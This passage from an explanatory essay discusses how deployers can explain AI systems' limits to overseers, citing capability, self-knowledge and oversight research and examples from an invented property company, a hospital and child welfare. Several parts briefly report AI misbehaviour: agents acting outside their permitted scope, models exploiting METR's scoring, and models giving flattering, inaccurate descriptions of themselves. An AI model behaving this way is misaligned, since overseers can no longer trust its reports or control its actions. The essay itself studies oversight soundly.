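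The clerk needs a different sentence, which is that these figures don't cover leases or letters.

Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and METR published new results on harder tasks on 20 November 2026. According to the full title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

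The new round also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He compares different kinds of measurement, so the size of the gap is debatable. But METR also says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, so a user should expect less from a model on a messy job than its horizon suggests.

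A model's performance can depend as much on the software around it as on the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by acting, without instructions. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, using a different harness for each. A harness is the program that passes the model what it needs to see and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of what has happened so far.

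Both scores are correct. The first is better for comparing models from different companies, because the harness gives none of them special help. The second shows what this model can do with software designed for it. A user who works with the model through a third company's product is using yet another harness, so she can't tell from either score how well the model will perform there. She could act on a statement such as "these results depend on the program you run the model in, so test it in ours before relying on it".

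### Can the system explain itself?

Researchers have found that a model's answers about its own weaknesses are poor evidence about the model, even when they are fluent. The company therefore can't rely on the clerk asking the assistant what it does badly, although this would save a lot of work.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before they attempted any. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

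Someone can be too confident overall and still have useful hunches about which cases are difficult, and the same goes for these estimates. Suppose the clerk's assistant gives a confidence figure with each of 100 answers about leases:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 80% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The assistant's average stated confidence is 89%, but only 73% of its answers are correct, so it is overconfident by 16 points. Yet the answers marked 80% are wrong three times as often as the others. Once someone has made this table, the clerk can treat "80%" as a sign to check the answer, which she would otherwise reasonably assume is probably right.

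Failing at tasks didn't fully correct the models' overconfidence. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid programming jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do about half of them. A success earned a dollar and a failure lost one. The models had access to the results of their earlier jobs, but even at the ninth job their average estimates of their chance of success were above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more as they went along, mostly because they turned down more jobs. They improved little at predicting which jobs they could do.

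*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* excluded hidden reasoning from those two experiments and used models from 2025 or earlier. A more recent paper, *Blind Spots* (October 2026), also found overconfidence in all the models it tested, on tasks they carried out through a computer's command line. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

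An overseer might want an assistant's self-description to predict whether it will succeed, and also whether it would give in if she argued with a correct answer or break a rule under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such descriptions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. They tested six small and mid-sized models, as well as three of the most advanced models with and without reasoning. For each evaluation, they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates of the behaviour across situations, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern and 0 no relationship.

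| What the researchers used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself, given a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
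| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have described AI assistants in general. Asking about "you" instead of "AI agents" made their answers more flattering but no more accurate. Where a high rate would be harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, in any school or university subject, but how often it did so varied by subject.

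The advanced models' self-reports were not significantly better than the small models', although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict the behaviour in those records, but also changed how it behaved, so part of what it had learned was out of date.

So if the clerk asks, "Do you ever misread break dates?", the assistant will give her a reasonable but favourably slanted guess about assistants like itself. The company could improve on that by recording its own test results and giving the assistant access to them. The assistant could then answer, "In the company's test, I misread 2 of 50, both in leases with handwritten changes." Blandfort and Pawar likewise suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could describe itself accurately. The assistant would then be a convenient way to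 share an explanation that people had worked out by testing.

### Developers' rules on stating limits

Developers instruct their models to admit uncertainty. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or missing knowledge where relevant, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with in a particular product, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

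OpenAI's ranking also gives a reason not to hedge every answer, because it places an unhedged right answer above a hedged one. If the assistant added "please verify this" to all 100 answers about leases, the clerk wouldn't know which ones to check, as with the general warnings discussed earlier. Hedges help her only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

These rules describe the companies' aims. The measurements of overconfidence show how far tested models fell short of them, so an overseer shouldn't treat a lack of caveats as a sign that an answer is safe. The deployer's instructions can also make the rules harder to follow, as when the property company asks for one-sentence answers.

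### Tool or companion?

A provider of a bleed detector has to say what the product is for, whereas much of a general-purpose assistant's apparent purpose comes from advertising and news coverage, which may present the same model as office software or as a friend. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether such differences in presentation change what people believe about the model.

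In November 2024, researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, but otherwise gave the same information. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

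People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were about half a point higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but no different for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the capacities mentioned in the video, so people had drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard.

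People who had watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings than those who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47). A short introduction can therefore make users more certain of their mental model, whether or not it makes that model more accurate.

The videos had a much smaller effect on reliance. In August 2025 another 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but people's answers agreed with Theta's about equally often in all four groups (74% to 77% of the time). The only difference was that people who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of the answers in which Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% overall.

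A system's stated purpose thus shapes what people think it is and may make them slightly more alert to visible faults, but it didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues tested only brief, low-stakes factual questions, so the companion label might do more harm when someone asks for personal advice. A provider that calls its assistant a companion should expect users to assume the assistant understands more than the provider has promised. Calling it a tool avoids some of that, but the clerk will still need to know about break dates.

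### What an agent's overseer needs to know

An assistant's wrong answer does harm only after someone acts on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake. The clerk who oversees the invoice agent therefore has to understand what it can do as well as what its outputs mean. Her explanation could fit on a card like this, with invented details:

| Question | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| What may it do? | Pay invoices of up to €2,000 from suppliers already on the list |
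| What can it reach? | The invoice mailbox, the supplier list and the company's bank account |
| What can nobody undo? | Any e-mail it sends, and any payment after 5 p.m., when the bank releases the money |
| When does it ask first? | Before a payment of more than €500, but not before it e-mails a supplier |
| How far can she trust its reports? | The bank statement shows what it paid, so check its daily summary against that |

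The first two answers differ, and the clerk needs to know both. The agent's instructions allow it to pay only listed suppliers, but its bank login would let it pay anyone. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents had acted outside the scope set for them. An instruction is therefore weaker protection than a bank account that can pay only listed suppliers.

Access can also change within a single product. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chat window may offer anything from answering questions to taking actions on websites, so users may not realise which request will have consequences. The explanation should appear when the product switches from answering questions to taking actions.

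Whether an action can be undone determines how quickly the overseer has to find a mistake. Suppose the agent handles 98% of invoices correctly and pays 40 a day. It will finish a day without an error only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), and will make about four wrong payments in a five-day week. That might be acceptable if the clerk checks the list at 4 p.m. and can cancel payments until 5 p.m. If she checks the next morning, the same error rate costs the company money.

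Users also need to know when an agent will ask for confirmation, because otherwise they can't tell what it means when the agent doesn't ask. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used agents as of December 2025, found that the rules vary. Three coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser carried on without asking once it had started. HubSpot's agents required approval by default, but could run without it when triggered automatically by an event. A user who switched from a more cautious product to Comet might take the lack of questions as a sign that nothing risky was happening.

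She should also know how to stop the agent. The developers of 20 of the 30 agents documented how to pause or stop them, but four agents that ran autonomously had no documented way to do so. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole system.

An agent's account of its own progress may be unreliable. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software repairs and asked for a new estimate of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence rose even on tasks they eventually failed, though more slowly than on tasks they completed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. However, several Sonnet models got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures when they had to reflect on the finished work. The clerk should therefore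 give little weight to an agent's report that it is almost done, but could reasonably ask it to review the payments it has completed.

A record made by other software is better still. The bank statement, for example, lists payments regardless of what the agent writes about them. METR similarly checks its own tests for runs in which a model passed by exploiting the scoring, and has people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a result. Some products make such checks easier. Ten of the 30 agents in the index showed a detailed record of their actions along with their reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning.

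The company can't count on finding all of this in the provider's documents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety.

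Staufer and colleagues read public material and didn't test the agents, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Business customers may also receive more information than the public does. Only four of the companies gave substantive comments on the entries about their products. A card for the model can't replace one for the agent, because whether an agent pays the wrong supplier also depends on its tools, its memory and the company's approval rules. The property company can fill in much of its own card by connecting the agent to a test account and sending it 20 invoices, some from unknown suppliers, some above the limit and some with altered bank details.

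## Is an informed overseer enough?

The most serious objection to relying on contextual explanations is that telling someone about a system's limits can make them responsible for errors they have no realistic way of preventing. A hospital could give its radiologist every fact recommended so far, and she could understand them all, yet still miss a bleed because 40 more scans were waiting. The hospital might then say it had warned her.

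### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably provide this oversight. Police in London judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct about three times as often as the matches were correct. When American judges depart from the advice of risk assessment tools, they often do so to detain people the tools would release. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

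Green also argues that the policies cause harm. Because someone is supposedly checking the system, officials can adopt a flawed one without fixing it, and can blame that person when it fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Telling the detectives about that figure might have made the blame look fairer, but the police would still have been using the same flawed system.

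In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, the court required something like a contextual explanation. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as a list of concerns about the tool came with the score. Judges could use the score to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. A list of concerns doesn't resolve this problem or help a judge identify which scores to doubt.

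His evidence against contextual explanations is weaker than it first appears. The studies of explanations he cites mostly concern an algorithm's reasons or inner workings, and later trials that taught people where an AI goes wrong had somewhat better results. But he also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. His point about legitimacy would hold even if overseers caught every error, because accurate surveillance can still be unjust.

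### Can a law keep someone aware of a bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that awareness alone will achieve much.

One reason is that many of the likely causes of the bias are outside the provider's control. They include tiredness, workload, task difficulty and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable for the result. A software company can improve the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a night. Shortening her shift might reduce the bias without making her any more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the deployer should share the duty. They derive this from the deployer's obligation to give overseers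 the necessary training and support.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue against this reading because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, so the measures have to work. A provider could also go too far the other way and design its product to make overseers doubt everything. That might protect the provider legally, but the hospital and its patients would suffer when radiologists rejected correct outputs.

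Enforcing the duty would be difficult. If a radiologist agrees with the software and both are wrong, she may have relied on it too much, or she may have made the same mistake independently. A court would usually need evidence from many decisions to tell which. Experts could check time stamps, for instance, to see whether she spends 20 seconds on unflagged scans and two minutes on flagged ones. Even that pattern could be a sensible use of her time if unflagged scans rarely contain a bleed.

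It is much easier to prove that a provider gave a warning than that the warning worked. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards require companies to follow current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. This would at least make it harder to defend a warning that research had found useless.

### What else the overseer needs

The best reply to these objections is that an explanation is one of several things an overseer needs. The others depend on what the oversight is supposed to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three aims, from easiest to hardest: handover, error detection and synergy.

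In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a scan never reaches the detector's server, the radiologist has to read it without the detector's help. The explanation has to cover how such a scan looks on the worklist, or she may take it for one the detector checked and left unflagged.

Error detection means finding wrong outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy requires her to also leave correct outputs in place, well enough that she and the detector together do better than either would alone. This is the appropriate reliance described at the start, and it is demanding for someone on a night shift.

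An explanation can't give an overseer the ability to detect errors, the time to look for them, the authority to act or an incentive to make the effort. Even if the radiologist understands the detector perfectly, she can still fail if she lacks just one of these.

An informed overseer may still be unable to see the error. Suppose she knows that the detector missed 7 of 20 bleeds on blurred scans, so she looks hard at a blurred scan with no flag. The patient moved so much that she can't see the bleed either. Looking at the same image again won't help, so she needs a second scan.

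Time is easier to plan for. In the invented hospital's test, 147 of 2,000 scans were blurred and unflagged, so a radiologist who reads 60 scans in a shift will see four or five such scans. At five extra minutes each, she needs about 22 more minutes. If the rota doesn't allow for that, she can skip the extra check or rush her other scans, and either way she knowingly takes a risk that the hospital created.

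Suppose she has the time and finds the bleed, but the emergency department doesn't wait for her report before sending home patients whose scans have no flag. The patient has already left when she reports the bleed. She knows that a missing flag on a blurred scan is weak evidence that there is no bleed, but she has no authority to hold the patient or change the department's rule.

Incentives can undermine oversight even when nobody forbids it. A hospital might rank radiologists by scans per hour and require a written reason only when they disagree with the detector. Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. When they applied their framework to hiring, they also found that two overseers without a clear division of work could each leave it to the other.

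Managers control most of these conditions. If the hospital has given the radiologist only an explanation, it should not hold her solely responsible for missing an error.

### Overriding errors without an explanation

If overseers can catch errors without knowing a system's limits, an explanation isn't strictly necessary either. Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a good test. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to give each case a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm.

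According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool is meant to reduce both missed signs of danger and needless investigations, and to make screeners' use of data more consistent. Screeners keep their discretion, but they need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation in the highest-risk cases, which the tool labels "mandatory screen-in".

Some of the scores were wrong because the software read zeros where the county's database held other values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a retrospective study of 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the screeners saw. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and nothing on the screen indicated which were wrong.

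| What the screeners saw | Share they sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| A "mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label that was wrong | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

The screeners did especially well when the score was too low. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. It is much less clear that the screeners corrected scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They had not ignored the tool, since the share of cases belonging in the mandatory group that were investigated rose from 58% to 71% after its introduction.

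The screeners could get these results without suspecting a fault. They had heard the call and could look up the same records that the software was misreading. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but a retrospective study can't separate the causes. "Wrong" here means different from what the tool should have calculated, so the results don't prove that a screener was right about a particular child.

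Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and questioned screeners at work, a method called contextual inquiry. They found that how far screeners relied on the tool depended partly on what they believed it could and couldn't do compared with themselves. It also depended on what they knew about the family that the tool did not, on pressure from the organisation, and on whether they thought the tool was predicting the right thing. The screeners had little basis for their beliefs about the tool, because it showed them a score without the reasons or data behind it. In separate design interviews, twelve screeners and supervisors in the county strongly favoured ideas that would help them understand the tool, control it and give feedback on it.

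The two studies suggest that people can catch some errors without an explanation. Someone with her own evidence and experience can override a bad score without knowing why it's bad. This protects against undiscovered faults, which no explanation could have listed. But the screeners followed 57% of the wrong mandatory labels, and they wanted to understand the tool better. Neither study tested whether an explanation would have lowered that figure.

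Like the screeners, the radiologist has the original image. An office clerk who sees only an assistant's summary of a lease lacks such evidence, but her company could put the lease beside the summary.

The child-welfare studies also complicate Green's claim that human discretion tends to add bias. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that Allegheny screeners working with the tool produced smaller racial disparities than its scores alone would have. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, although the size of the reduction was uncertain. Discretion seems to have worked better in these agencies than in the courts Green describes, so it would be a mistake to generalise from either.

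### Does a more accurate system make oversight harder?

An informed overseer may not be enough, for two reasons. First, organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own, so the staff now have a harder job than before. Second, errors become rare, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

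Suppose the invented detector misses 10 bleeds in 2,000 scans and the radiologist catches six of them, leaving four undiagnosed. An update then halves the detector's misses to five. If she still caught 60% of them, only two would go undiagnosed. But if she has come to trust the detector so much that she catches only one, four bleeds go undiagnosed, the same number as before the update.

Her detection rate would have to fall from 60% to 20% for that to happen, and any smaller drop would leave patients safer than before. The research cited by Green and by Gaube and colleagues makes some loss of vigilance likely, but neither paper measures whether that loss cancels out the benefit of a better system, so oversight could become harder while the overall result improves.

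An explanation can help by showing where the system still makes errors, for example on blurred scans. Overseers can stay alert more easily for a few blurred scans each shift than for every scan.

Explaining a system to an overseer can't keep her attentive for eight hours, and it may even make her less attentive. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that earlier research found people's reliance on a system varies with both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. An introduction that opens with a very high accuracy figure could therefore encourage the complacency it is supposed to prevent. An introduction that gives such a figure should also describe the kinds of cases in which the system does worse.

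An explanation also cannot preserve the skills an overseer needs to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who leave work to AI get less practice and may lose the expertise needed to oversee it. The Allegheny screeners had learned their job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new staff would do as well. A hospital could have radiologists record their own reading of some scans before they see the detector's result. Green cites evidence that prompting people in this way can improve their decisions, and it would also give the radiologists practice.

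### How a deployer can check that its explanation works

A deployer can check human oversight with a checklist, a test or both, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares these approaches. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. It is cheap and quick, but a hospital could tick every box even if its radiologists never caught an error.

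An empirical test measures whether overseers working with the system notice errors and step in when they should. It provides much better evidence than a checklist, but it takes time and people who know how to run such studies. The results may not apply elsewhere, and it's unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if the organisation can justify it afterwards.

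A hospital could start by asking its radiologists a few comprehension questions. One could be how many of 100 blurred scans without a flag contain a bleed (about five). Another could be what they can conclude from a missing flag on a child's scan (nothing, because nobody has tested the detector on children). These questions test whether radiologists can interpret the detector's output, whereas asking them to state its sensitivity would mostly test their memory.

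Next, the hospital could plant errors by giving each radiologist 60 old scans with known diagnoses and making the detector's output wrong on 20 of them. The scans should be in a separate practice list, since a false output on a current patient's scan could cause harm. The hospital would then count how many wrong outputs and how many right outputs each radiologist overrides, because the disclosure trials showed that the first number means little without the second.

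| Comprehension answers | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Few | Few | She hasn't understood the explanation |
| Mostly right | Few | Few | She understands it but can't see the errors, or lacks the time or incentive to look |
| Mostly right | Many | Many | It has made her suspicious of everything |
| Mostly right | Many | Few | She can tell right outputs from wrong ones, at least in a practice session |

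If a radiologist understands the explanation but overrides few of the AI's errors, the hospital could repeat the test with different scans and no time limit. If she then catches many more, she probably needs a lighter workload rather than a rewritten introduction. To find out whether the introduction makes a difference, the hospital could have half the radiologists take the test before reading it and half afterwards.

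A radiologist who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The hospital should therefore judge the explanation on the pooled results and be cautious about ranking individuals. People may also be unusually alert during the test, because errors are far more common in it than in practice. A realistic error rate would avoid this but would make the test far too long.

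The hospital should therefore look at real work too. Its records can show how often radiologists disagree with the detector, but not who was right. Experts would need to review a sample of both the outputs radiologists accepted and those they overrode, using later scans and final diagnoses where possible. A very low override rate might mean the radiologists have stopped checking, or that the detector is very good.

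Planted errors work only where people agree on what an error is, and for some systems nobody can say with certainty which outputs were right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But a recruiter who knows the candidates might reasonably consider the selection fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

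Even outcome data may not show whether a tool is more accurate with or without human oversight. *Extended Analysis* first found that the Allegheny tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than screeners using it, but a second analysis found it 2% less accurate. The researchers concluded they couldn't say which was better. A county in that position can still test whether its screeners understand the score, but it can't easily tell whether they override it too often.

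Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A hospital could likewise test its radiologists' oversight of the detector before relying on it. If radiologists who understand the blur warning and have plenty of time still miss most of the planted errors on blurred scans, the hospital shouldn't rely on them to catch the detector's errors on those scans. It should improve the detector, repeat blurred scans where that is safe, or stop using the detector on them.
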